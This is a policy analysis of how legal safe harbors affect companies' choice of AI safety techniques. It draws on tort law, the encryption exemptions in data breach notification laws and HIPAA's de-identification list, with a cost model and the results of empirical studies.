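# Regulatory safe harbors and the choice of AI safety techniques

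## What a safe harbor is and how it changes a company's choice of technique

A safe harbor is a legal rule that relieves a party of liability, a penalty or a duty if it meets a stated condition. It usually accompanies a vaguer rule and settles in advance how part of that rule applies. The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) gives the example of E-Verify, the US government's online system for checking whether a new employee may work in the country. Passing the check automatically counts as compliance. An employee who does not pass has not necessarily broken a rule, and can offer other proof, such as a green card.

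Lawyers use the term "safe harbor" far more than legislators do. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, found it in only a handful of US Code section titles but hundreds of times in the annotations to the Code. Because statutes rarely use the label, readers have to recognize a safe harbor by its effect.

A safe harbor can influence which technology companies use because it protects only those that meet its condition. Most US states require companies to tell people when their data is stolen, but they excuse companies that had encrypted the data, and companies adopted encryption. A legislature could similarly spare AI companies some liability if they used a particular safety measure. This could certainly get companies to adopt the measure, but whether it would make AI safer depends on how much liability they face without the harbor and what they would have done about it on their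 own.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most of the liability at issue here comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes its two basic rules. Under negligence, the usual rule, a company that causes harm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Under strict liability, which courts apply mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

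Defective products are a partial exception. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, an injured buyer has to prove only that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury, not that the seller was negligent. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that this "strict" rule has moved back toward negligence for complaints about designs or warnings. In a design case, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative existed. Many complaints about AI systems would be about design or warnings, so they would often depend on whether the developer had acted reasonably.

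Negligence law already resembles a safe harbor, since a company that takes enough care owes no damages. But a court decides how much care was enough only after the harm has happened, and it can find a company negligent even if the company followed industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, tugboats without radio receivers missed storm warnings. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device.

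Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported cases involving railroads, cars, medical devices and digital platforms. Across these industries, compliance with a technical standard almost never settles a case, and noncompliance rarely does so by itself. They expect courts to be at least as wary of AI standards, which standards bodies are writing before there is much experience of accidents. Courts do defer to a standard when a statute expressly requires it, so a company that wants certainty in advance has to get it from a legislature.

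### The legal forms, from strongest to weakest

The strongest form of safe harbor a legislature can offer is an exemption, under which the duty never arises. A reporting exemption, for example, removes the duty to report an incident if a stated protection was in place. The next strongest is immunity, which bars a claim for harm that has already happened, even if the person has a good complaint.

A liability safe harbor limits lawsuits or damages after harm has occurred, and it can take several forms. An affirmative defense lets the lawsuit proceed, but the claim fails if the defendant proves that it met the safe harbor's condition. A rebuttable presumption requires the court to draw a conclusion in the company's favor, for instance that it took reasonable care, unless the other side disproves it. A cap on damages lets the injured person win but limits the payout. The weakest form makes compliance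 a factor that the court may weigh with the rest of the evidence, which is roughly how courts already treat compliance with a standard.

The ranking is rough, because a form can be stronger or weaker in practice than on paper. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards. According to FindLaw's *Compliance with Government Standards*, which reprints the statute, a plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information. Honda relied on the presumption in *American Honda v. Milburn*, a Texas case about the seat belt in an Odyssey minivan. According to a dissenting opinion in the Texas courts, the majority had added conditions no plaintiff could satisfy, which made the "rebuttable" presumption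 conclusive in effect.

Descriptions of bills can be just as inconsistent. Earlier versions of SB 813, California's law on outside verification of AI systems, offered a legal protection that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) calls civil immunity, a note by the law firm Pillsbury calls an affirmative defense, and the legislative digest on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page calls a rebuttable presumption.

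Lawmakers can also combine these forms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a full safe harbor for AI developers against tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing a model. It also considers milder versions. One would end the protection at a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Another would replace the full safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption covering all tort claims.

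### Rules about techniques, results and procedures

The condition matters as much as the legal form. The condition of a technique rule is that a company use a particular method, such as installing a particular type of valve, an example from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on safety rules for hazardous industries. The condition of a performance rule is a measured result, however achieved, such as a building that all its occupants can leave within a set time. The condition of a process rule is that a company follow a management procedure, such as running a safety program with regular reviews. In contrasting process rules with the other two types, *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) describes them as directing companies to plan toward a public goal and leaving them free to choose the measures.

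Tort liability is also a rule about ends in the National Academies' scheme, because it makes a company pay for an accident but lets the company decide how to avoid one. A safe harbor conditioned on using a particular technique replaces part of that liability with a rule about means. This does no harm if lawmakers have picked the best means, but if they haven't, companies have less reason to look for it.

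### A simple model of the choice

Economists usually treat safety as a matter of minimizing cost. In Shavell's version a company adds what it spends on care to the harm it expects to pay for, and chooses the level of care that makes the sum smallest. The same idea works for a choice between techniques. Let *k* be the cost of a safety measure, *p* the chance of harm when the company uses it, and *L* the liability the company expects if harm occurs. The company picks the option with the lowest

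*k* + *pL*.

A safe harbor cuts *L* by a share *s*, but only for the listed technique, meaning the measure the safe harbor names or in practice requires. The company's cost for that technique becomes *k* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*, while the cost of every other option stays the same.

Suppose the real harm, if it happens, is always 100. The company has three options:

- do nothing, at no cost, with a 10% chance of harm;
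- use the listed technique, at a cost of 1, with a 4% chance of harm;
- use a better technique that the law does not list, also at a cost of 1, with a 2% chance of harm.

This example assumes the safe harbor removes 80% of liability. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real AI risk. The table shows the company's total cost for each option at three levels of liability.

| Liability *L* | Nothing | Listed, no harbor | Listed, with harbor | Better, unlisted | Company's choice, without and with the harbor | Expected harm |
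|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.10 | nothing; nothing | 10; 10 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 1.24 | nothing; listed | 10; 4 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 1.80 | 3.00 | better; listed | 2; 4 |

At a liability of 5, the company would rather run the risk than spend 1 on any safety measure, and the harbor changes nothing because it removes so little liability. At 12, the harbor works as its supporters hope. A company that would have done nothing adopts the listed technique, and expected harm falls from 10 to 4. At 100, the company would have bought the better technique without the harbor. The harbor makes the listed technique cheaper for the company, so it switches, and expected harm doubles from 2 to 4.

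So a harbor changes a company's choice only where the company faces liability, and it does harm where the company would otherwise have chosen a better technique. With these numbers, the harbor helps only in a narrow range, when liability is between about 10.9 and 12.5. Below that range, companies do nothing with or without the harbor. Above it, they would have picked the better technique without the harbor. If no better technique existed, the useful range would extend to about 16.7, and beyond that the harbor would only reward companies for what they were going to do anyway. The case for listing a technique is therefore strongest when it is clearly the best available and companies are close to adopting it.

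The effect also depends on how much liability the harbor removes. Because the two techniques cost the same and the listed one is twice as likely to fail, a harbor that removed less than half of the liability would not lead any company to abandon the better one. But at a liability of 12, the harbor has to remove more than 58% to get a company to do anything. A weaker legal form is therefore less likely to draw companies away from the better technique, but also less likely to get them to act.

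In theory, a better rule would give the same 80% reduction to any technique that brought the chance of harm down to 4% or less. Under this performance rule, the better technique would cost the company 1.05 at a liability of 12 and 1.40 at a liability of 100, less than the listed one in both cases, and expected harm would be 2 in both. But someone has to be able to measure the chance of harm, which is feasible for a valve and much harder for a rare failure of an AI system. That difficulty is the main reason a legislature might settle for naming a technique.

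Even a performance rule stops working if it removes all liability, because both techniques then cost the company exactly 1 and it has no reason to prefer the safer one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, raises a related concern about blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which it describes as a cruder proxy for liability insurance. It would be cruder because an insurer that can see how careful its customer is will charge less for the model's 2% risk than for its 4% risk, whereas a certificate gives the same protection to every company that qualifies.

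### Where the liability comes from, and what the model leaves out

Shavell gives several reasons why a company might expect to pay only 5 or 12 for a harm of 100. The harm may exceed everything the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would recover. The first reason matters most for the largest AI risks, since a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay. In that case, a safe harbor from tort claims has little influence on a company's choice of technique, unless the law also imposes fines or makes companies carry insurance.

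Raising liability first, so that a safe harbor has some liability to shield companies from, may not increase spending on safety. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), extra liability for the company that supplies an AI model makes safety spending more worthwhile, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. Either effect can be larger. In one case, the supplier passes the liability on to its customers through higher fees, and nobody's safety spending changes.

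The *k* + *pL* model also assumes that the company will build the product. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) drops that assumption and makes the best economic case for safe harbors. In its model, only unsafe companies need extra precautions, but courts sometimes mistake one kind of company for the other. Even a safe company therefore risks a large damages award and may stay out of the market. That is a loss to society if the activity is worth more to the public than to the company, as with a new drug.

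Their remedy is for a regulator to assess companies beforehand and limit the liability of those it finds safe. If the activity is valuable enough, the best rule is to protect those companies completely. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages but not end liability, because regulators make mistakes too and will approve some unsafe companies. The argument is sound, but it supports a somewhat different rule from the one in the table. Their regulator assesses each company's risk, while a technique rule depends only on whether the company used the listed method, which tracks the risk more closely in some cases than in others.

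A safe harbor can also disadvantage companies outside it, although in principle it sets no rule for them. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that in practice people may treat conduct outside the boundary as illegal even though no rule prohibits it, especially when intermediaries apply the rule and want to avoid uncertainty and the expense of checking. An insurer or a large customer might well insist on the listed AI safety technique simply because it is listed. In the model, the safe harbor would then raise the cost of the better technique as well as lower the cost of the listed one.

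### Lock-in

The example so far assumes that the better technique already exists. Usually somebody has to invent it first, and a safe harbor affects whether that is worth doing. Without the harbor, the company facing a liability of 100 would pay up to 3 for the better technique, because the listed one costs 1 and the better one saves it 2 more in expected liability. With the harbor, it would refuse the better technique even if it were free, because the remaining liability would cost it 2, while the listed technique costs 1.80 in total. For the company to choose a new technique at the same price as the listed one, the new technique's chance of harm would have to be below 0.8%, which is five times safer than the listed one. Few investors will pay for research that has to meet that standard. The result is lock-in, the continued use of a listed technique after better ones exist, because the law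 still rewards it.

There is some evidence that liability affects invention in this way. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied US states that capped damages for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses between 1985 and 2005. Patenting of medical instruments fell by about 14% where a cap was in place, mostly after five years. They argue that doctors buy some devices to avoid being sued, so a cap shrinks the market for those devices. Consistent with this, the fall was large in surgery and orthopedics, where malpractice claims are common, and slight in dentistry and optics, where they are few. The caps did not favor any listed technique, so the study supports the first half of the argument, that less liability leads to less invention, but does not test the second.

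More liability does not always help either, because lawsuits can keep safer products off the market as well as dangerous ones. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a later study of lawsuits against device makers, found that the companies sued and others selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products afterwards, though they did not patent less.

Ordinary tort law can also lock in old techniques. *Torts and Innovation* argues that courts, by measuring care against custom, tax innovators and subsidize those who copy conventional technology. A legislature can remove the penalty for going first by listing a promising technique before it becomes customary, a benefit of safe harbors that the table does not show. Once a better technique arrives, the same listing discourages companies from switching, and the harm depends on how quickly the list can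 be changed. In the example, each year of delay adds 2 to expected harm for every company that would have switched. An agency that can amend the list by regulation may act faster than a legislature that must pass a new statute. A performance rule needs no amendment to admit a new technique, although its threshold can also become outdated.

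## Breach notification laws and the spread of encryption

A breach notification law requires an organization to tell people when someone obtains their personal data without permission. California passed the first such law in the United States after a breach at a state data center in April 2002 exposed the state's payroll records. The state took a month to discover the breach and two more weeks to tell its employees (Winn, 2009, *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?*).

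The California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002) took effect on July 1, 2003. It required state agencies, and any business that operated in California and held computerized personal information, to notify every California resident whose "unencrypted personal information" had reached, or had probably reached, an unauthorized person.

The safe harbor is an exemption from reporting. The duty to notify applies only to "unencrypted" data, so it does not arise if a thief takes encrypted data. Burdon, Reid and Low, in *Encryption Safe Harbours and Data Breach Notification Laws*, give two reasons for such exemptions. They spare people notices about breaches that probably cannot hurt them, and they give organizations an incentive to encrypt. California's legislators also had the second reason in mind. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, quotes a 2015 analysis for the state Assembly,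 according to which the provision "serves to encourage" businesses and agencies to adopt encryption.

Other states began to copy California's law in 2005, the year the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold about 145,000 people's records to criminals posing as a small business. ChoicePoint was a Georgia company, but California law required the disclosure. By 2018 every state had a breach notification law.

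State breach notification laws differed in how they treated encryption. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) read the state laws in force at the end of 2008. By their count, 26 states, including California, had a blanket exemption, which excused a company from notifying people about encrypted data even if the thief also had the key. In ten more, including New York, the exemption did not apply if someone had compromised the key. Four states and the District of Columbia did not explicitly exempt encrypted data. The remaining ten states had no breach law or a very narrow one.

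Many states also followed California in leaving "encryption" undefined. Makers of security software were lobbying Congress for a similar exemption in federal law, according to *Storm Brews Over Encryption Safe Harbor in Data Breach Bills* (Carlson, 2005). The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that under California's version a company could encrypt its data "with a trivial algorithm" and escape the duty to notify.

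Some states tried to close this gap with a definition. Ohio's required encryption to leave a low probability that anyone could make sense of the data, which is close to a performance rule. Massachusetts added a minimum key length of 128 bits and let a state department change the definition by regulation. Maine allowed any "generally accepted practices". Burdon and colleagues think Maine's test was poor, since legislators had passed breach laws partly because general practice was so bad.

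### Keys and passwords

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure and a key, usually a long random number, to make data unreadable. Anyone with the right key can recover the data. The procedure can be public because the security depends on keeping the key secret. An organization that encrypts a database can therefore guard just the key instead of every copy of the database.

The hard part of encryption is guarding the key, and attacks on how organizations handle keys are far more common than attacks on the mathematics of the encryption. A common type of key can have up to 39 digits, too many for most people to remember, so the organization has to store it where authorized staff can easily reach it and thieves cannot. The worst place is another file on the same laptop as the data. More often, the software locks the key with a password, and then the data is only as safe as the password. Burdon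 and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program guessed 67% of 150 real users' passwords. The best practice is to keep the key on a separate device, but this is expensive and inconvenient.

A theft in Detroit shows why a blanket exemption for encrypted data can be a problem. In August 2006 someone stole a laptop from a nurse's car. It held the names, Social Security numbers and care details of 28,400 hospital patients. The hospital had encrypted the data, but the nurse kept the username and password with the computer, so the encryption was worthless. A blanket exemption would excuse a hospital in this position from notifying its patients, but New York's version would still require notice.

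A thief with a stolen password may not need the encryption key, because an online records system decrypts data automatically for anyone who logs in. Attackers broke into the retailer TJX through a wireless network that used an encryption protocol already known to be insecure. They then captured employees' passwords, which crossed the company's internal network unencrypted. They had access for about 18 months and took 94 million records.

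### The strength of the incentive

The more a breach would otherwise cost a company, the more reason the exemption gave it to encrypt. Jones, in *Data Breaches*, cites testimony to Congress by Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. Litan estimated that encryption would cost $5 per customer account in the first year and $1 a year after that, while ChoicePoint had spent $79 per account because of its breach. Jones considers encryption a bargain at these figures.

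The comparison leaves out the chance of a breach. In Miller and Tucker's data, about 1.9% of hospitals had a publicized breach in a given year. At that rate and at Litan's prices, five years of encryption would cost $9 per account and save about $7.50. The saving would be smaller if breaches exposed only some of the records, or if encryption failed to prevent some notices. It would be larger if a breach cost $197 per record, a 2009 estimate that Winn cites. So it was not obvious whether encryption was worth the money, and a safe harbor can change what a company does in such cases.

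Winn doubts that the incentive to encrypt was strong, because no agency checked whether companies reported their breaches. Companies could keep quiet at little risk, so an exemption from reporting was worth little to them. Winn also points to low adoption. In a study of 60 US companies, only 7% had encrypted their sensitive data from end to end, and 47% had not finished encrypting their laptops.

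Burdon and colleagues think the laws increased the use of encryption, and rely mainly on surveys by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In 2009, 67% of 997 US managers and executives said their organization used encryption primarily to limit data breaches. The share who said they had adopted it to comply with privacy or security regulations rose from 51% in 2007 to 64% in 2009. In Australia, which had no breach notification law, the corresponding figures for 2009 were 33% and 15%. A 2007 set of interviews with chief security officers, by a law clinic at Berkeley, also supports their view.

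This evidence is weak. Only 6.7% of the Americans whom Ponemon approached in 2009 gave usable answers, and people interested in encryption were probably more likely to reply. PGP, which sold encryption software, had sponsored the previous year's survey. The Australian comparison is also less clear than it looks, because 79% of respondents there said they used encryption to comply with the national Privacy Act. Many Australian companies evidently had legal reasons to encrypt even without a breach law.

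But Winn's figures do not settle the question either, because they measure how many companies had finished encrypting. An exemption could have had a large effect even if most companies still had work to do. Measuring that effect requires comparing similar organizations with and without the exemption.

### The hospital study

Miller and Tucker used an annual industry survey to track whether 4,325 US hospitals used encryption from 2005 to 2008. They compared adoption before and after each state's breach law took effect, then did the same for states whose laws excluded organizations already covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

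| Type of state law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket exemption for encrypted data | 38% | 52% |
| No blanket exemption | 50% | 54% |
| Hospitals excluded, blanket exemption | 47% | 54% |
| Hospitals excluded, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% |

Encryption adoption rose much more in the states with a blanket exemption. Miller and Tucker estimate that the exemption raised adoption by about 11 percentage points, after accounting for differences between hospitals, fixed differences between states, and national trends.

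The last two rows are a check on this result. In states where the breach law did not apply to hospitals, adoption rose by seven or eight points with or without the exemption for encrypted data. If states with the exemption had differed in some other way that also led their hospitals to encrypt, adoption should have risen faster in those states even where the law did not apply to hospitals.

The check is useful but limited. Miller and Tucker list only seven states whose breach laws excluded organizations covered by HIPAA, and four of those had a blanket exemption. The check also does not rule out a simpler explanation for part of the main result, that hospitals in the exempting states, which started at 38%, were just catching up with the rest. The two groups in the check started almost level, so there was little catching up to do.

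The 11-point difference may, however, understate the effect of having an exemption rather than none. The states without a blanket exemption include some that exempted encrypted data unless the key was also compromised. Hospitals there also had some reason to encrypt, so the difference measures the extra effect of a blanket exemption over a narrower one or none. It is still the best evidence that the exemption worked as an incentive. But nearly half of hospitals in the states with a blanket exemption were still not using encryption after the law took effect, which fits Winn's view that the incentive was limited.

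Miller and Tucker's other main finding was that hospitals that used encryption were more likely to suffer a publicized data loss. The difference was about 0.4 percentage points a year after controlling for size, finances and other software. Hospitals with more data to lose may simply have been more likely to encrypt it, so Miller and Tucker used the exemption as a natural experiment. It gave hospitals a reason to encrypt that presumably had nothing to do with how much data they were about to lose. In this analysis, encryption appeared to raise the chance of a publicized loss by about 1.5 points a year, with a margin of error from 1.0 to 1.9, compared with an average rate of 1.9%.

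They suggest several explanations. Staff may take less care of a laptop if they believe nobody else can read it. Encryption also does little to stop insiders, and a hospital that has installed it may become complacent about who can log in. At the mortgage company Countrywide, which advertised its encryption, an employee downloaded the records of up to two million customers and prospects to sell. Finally, a hospital that encrypts because the law rewards it may do the job less thoroughly than one that wants to protect its patients. This would account for the larger estimate in the natural experiment, which measures the effect only on hospitals that encrypted because of the exemption.

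The breakdown by type of loss gives some support to the insider explanation. When Miller and Tucker used the natural experiment on each type separately, only the rise in fraud was statistically significant. The evidence for staff carelessness is weaker, because the rise in lost equipment was significant only in the simpler analysis.

The finding about losses is less certain than the one about adoption. About half of the hospital-years in the data involved encryption, so an effect of 1.5 percentage points implies a yearly rate of publicized losses of roughly 2.6% with encryption and 1.1% without it. It is hard to believe that carelessness and complacency more than doubled the rate. The data also include few losses, which occurred in only about 330 of the 17,300 hospital-years, and only about 65 of those involved fraud. Volunteers collected the cases from news reports and public records.

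The measures were also crude. The survey recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that had encrypted a few laptops counted the same as one that had encrypted everything. Miller and Tucker counted publicized losses rather than harm to patients, so a lost laptop counted even if nobody could ever read its well-encrypted data. They think encryption very likely limits the harm when someone steals data. The study shows that the exemption got hospitals to adopt the listed technique, but not whether patients were better or worse off.

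Exempting encrypted data from breach notification makes it harder to tell whether the encryption held, because companies that do not have to report a loss leave no public record of it. An exemption from reporting AI incidents would likewise make it harder to tell whether the safety measure it rewarded had worked.

### Exemption, presumption or one factor among many

A legislature can reward encryption without fully exempting encrypted data. Of ten federal bills from 2007 that Jones classified, three exempted encrypted data, six created a rebuttable presumption that a breach of encrypted data posed no risk, and one treated encryption as a factor in judging whether the breach was likely to cause harm.

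Burdon and colleagues tested these approaches against the ways encryption fails. An exemption like California's depends only on whether the data was encrypted, so it can excuse a company that used a broken method, and even one whose attacker logged in with a stolen password.

A rebuttable presumption is better in theory, because it no longer applies if someone has compromised the encryption. But the breached company usually has to find the evidence against itself. It can be very hard to tell what an intruder saw, and a company that looks less carefully is less likely to find something it must report. The House of Representatives passed a bill with such a presumption in December 2009, but it never became law.

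They prefer the third approach, in which the company has to show, after each breach, that its encryption was adequate in the circumstances. They argue that the risk depends on facts that no general rule can capture, such as where the key was, who took the data and what it contained. The theft of a laptop with only a few names on it could get people killed if the names belong to police informants. They would also require companies to tell a regulator about every unauthorized acquisition of data, and to tell individuals only if there was a reasonable risk of harm. The regulator could order a company to notify people if it disagreed with the company's assessment.

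The proposal by Burdon and colleagues would catch many of the cases that a blanket exemption misses, but it would also weaken the incentive to encrypt, because companies would learn only after a breach whether the regulator considered their encryption adequate. Burdon and colleagues accept that the proposal would probably raise compliance costs, but they do not discuss its effect on adoption. An exemption that lapses when someone takes the key seems a reasonable compromise. It would require notice when a laptop is stolen along with its password, and companies could still plan around it.

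### How the rules changed

California eventually adopted that compromise. It first defined encryption in a law that took effect on January 1, 2016, according to the National Law Review's *Changes to California's Data Breach Notification Requirements* (2015). The definition covers data made unreadable by a method generally accepted in information security, so it does not tie companies to a particular algorithm.

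The California Legislature's *AB 2828* (2016) then dealt with stolen keys. The first version required notice if an unauthorized person had acquired the key at any time before or after the breach, but an amendment in May narrowed this. Under the final law, a company must notify people if the thief probably has both the encrypted data and the key, and the company reasonably believes that the key could make the data readable. The change took effect on January 1, 2017, according to the law firm Mintz, and is still in the law.

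California kept its blanket exemption for encrypted data for more than 13 years, although Schneier and others had pointed out its weaknesses by 2005. Long before California changed its law, other states had written narrower exemptions that it could have used as a model. Colorado also had a blanket exemption in 2008 but now requires notice if the thief has the encryption key.

Since 2009, federal law has required hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA to notify patients of breaches of "unsecured" health information. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services determines what counts as secured. Congress told the department to update this guidance every year, which it can do without a new statute. For encryption, the guidance refers to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and also requires that the key has not been compromised. This is stricter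 than the early state exemptions, since a trivial algorithm would not qualify. The department also refused to treat redaction, or blacking out parts of a record, as a way to secure paper records, even though several states had treated redaction as equivalent to encryption.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, relies less on a named technique. Article 34 requires an organization to tell people about a breach that is likely to put them at high risk. It waives this duty if the organization had applied measures that make the data unintelligible to anyone without authorization, "such as encryption". A different technique with the same result would also qualify, so this is close to a performance rule. The organization must still report the breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and the regulator can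 order the organization to tell the people affected. These rules are fairly close to what Burdon and colleagues had proposed.

### Effects on identity theft

Kesari's 2023 study comes closer to measuring harm. It uses about 20 years of identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not, chosen so that reports in the mix had followed a similar trend before adoption. The provision's estimated effect is the difference between the state and the mix after adoption.

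| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notice required for encrypted data if the key was also taken | −11.5% |
| Notice to the state attorney general or another regulator | −9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | −9.3% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| First breach notification law of any kind | −5.6% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for breaches the company judges to be low-risk | +4.9% |

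The largest fall came in states that required notice when a thief took encrypted data along with the key. This supports the case against blanket exemptions. A company that loses its exemption if the key is stolen has more reason to protect the key, and people who hear about such a breach can freeze their credit or watch their accounts.

Still, the direction of the result is more believable than its size. An 11.5% fall is surprisingly large for such a narrow provision, since only some breaches involve encrypted data, and the thief also gets the key in only some of those. States often amend several parts of a breach law together, as California did in 2015, so the estimate may include the effects of other changes. National companies may improve their security everywhere in response to one state's law, which would make the comparison between states less reliable. The data covers only reported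 identity theft.

The last row of the table shows that reports of identity theft went up where companies had to notify people even about breaches they judged to be low-risk. Kesari mentions that notices might lead more people to report identity theft without any increase in the crime itself, but finds little evidence for this. Another possible explanation is that people start to ignore notices when they receive too many about harmless breaches, which was the concern behind the original exemption.

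Earlier studies mostly treated breach laws as a single policy, and they disagreed about whether the laws worked. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%, while Greenwood and Vaaler found no reduction in the number of breaches. Kesari's results suggest that the details of the laws explain part of the disagreement.

The fall seen in states that required notice to a regulator is also relevant to Winn's complaint that nobody enforced the early laws. A regulator that hears about breaches can investigate them and penalize companies that handled them badly, so both the duty to report and the exemption from it matter more to a company. In *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, Thaw calls breach notification laws a major driver of data protection in US organizations, but argues that they should be part of a broader system of security regulation. Miller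 and Tucker also conclude that lawmakers should promote access controls and staff training alongside encryption, because an exemption that rewards encryption alone gives companies no extra reason to invest in the other two.

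## The health privacy list of 18 identifiers

HIPAA's Privacy Rule limits how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use and share information about patients. The limits no longer apply once the information is "de-identified", meaning that it does not identify anyone and there is no reasonable basis to believe that it could. An organization may then sell the data or put it online without asking the patients. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the rule in the early 2000s and gave organizations two ways to de-identify information, which its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains.

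One way to de-identify health data is what HHS calls the Safe Harbor method, which requires an organization to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier. The organization must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify a patient. The other way is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge finds that the risk of re-identification is "very small" and documents the analysis.

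The list is a technique rule. Expert determination is close to a performance rule, although HHS sets no number for the "very small" risk of identification it allows. The Privacy Rule stops protecting data once either method is satisfied, so an organization gains nothing under the rule by making its data safer than the cheaper method requires.

### What the list removes

Most of the listed items directly identify a person, such as names, phone and fax numbers, Social Security numbers, license plates and fingerprints. The organization deletes these. Researchers often need dates and places, so the rule lets organizations keep them in a less precise form. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The table shows what happens to an invented patient's record.

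| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ruth Keller | removed |
| Date of birth | March 14, 1931 | 1934 or earlier |
| Sex | Female | Female |
| Home | 12 Elm Street, Charlestown, New Hampshire 03603 | New Hampshire, ZIP code 000 |
| Medical record number | 4471902 | removed |
| Date of admission | June 3, 2024 | 2024 |
| Diagnosis | Broken hip | Broken hip |
| Occupation | Retired teacher | Retired teacher |
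| Surgeon | Alan Price | Alan Price |

Only the year of a date may stay. People aged 90 or over go into a single group because there are so few of them, so this patient's exact year of birth must be removed too. An organization may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The ZIP code 02138, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would become 021, but codes beginning with 036 cover too few people and become 000. The surgeon's name can stay because the list covers only identifiers of patients and their relatives, employers and household members. The occupation can stay unless it singles the patient out, as "current President of State University" would.

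### Linking a record to a name

Deleting the name from a record does little good if the other details can still be linked to the person. To make that link, an attacker needs a distinctive record, a second source that contains names, and some information that appears in both.

In the best-known example, Massachusetts Governor William Weld collapsed at a graduation ceremony in 1996 and spent a night in hospital. The state's insurance agency for public employees had given researchers hospital data with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and found only one man on it with Weld's birth date and ZIP code. Sweeney then picked out Weld's hospital record and sent it to the governor's office. The episode strongly influenced the HIPAA rule.

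Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that the voter list was weaker evidence than it seemed. It covered only about 55% of Cambridge's residents, so another man with Weld's birth date could have lived in the same ZIP code without appearing on it. Barth-Jones estimates a 62% chance that Weld was the only man in his ZIP code with that birth date. The match was convincing because the news had already reported when and where Weld was hospitalized, and his diagnosis.

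The HIPAA list protects well against matching records to the voter list. According to estimates that HHS cites, a full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04%. The list protects less against matching records to the news reports, because the diagnosis stays in the record.

### Tests of the list

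The main test in the list's favor was a study by Kwok and Lafky for the federal government. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, they tried to match 15,000 hospital admission records that met the list's standard to a marketing file of 30,000 records. They found 20 suspected matches, of which two (0.013% of the hospital records) were correct, and an attacker would not have known which two.

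The attack used only three-digit ZIP code, birth year, sex, marital status and Hispanic ethnicity, according to *Informing the Public* (Barth-Jones, 2019). It therefore tested the list against the kind of attack the list was designed to stop.

Sweeney's later work started from what people might already know about a particular patient. *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* compared newspaper stories about people in hospital with Washington State's hospital data, which had no names. Of the 81 people in the stories, 35 matched exactly one hospital record. But the data included five-digit ZIP codes, so it did not meet the HIPAA standard, which state hospital databases are not required to follow.

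In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated the exercise in Maine and Vermont, and also tried it after cutting the data down to the HIPAA standard.

| State | People in news stories | Unique matches in the data as released | Unique matches after applying the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

The list prevented most of the matches but not all of them. The Vermont figure is imprecise because it depends on only five matches.

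The highest rate came from data outside medicine. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, by Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, used records from a study of pollution in California homes. One team held the names, and a second team tried to work them out from data that met the HIPAA standard. The second team used property tax records and a commercial people-search website, and correctly named 8 of the 32 participants from one neighborhood. The data described each home's rooms and size, which the HIPAA list does not cover. When the researchers replaced exact birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the second team could name only one participant. The list allows exact birth years, so a slightly stricter rule would have prevented most of these identifications.

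### Two readings of the evidence

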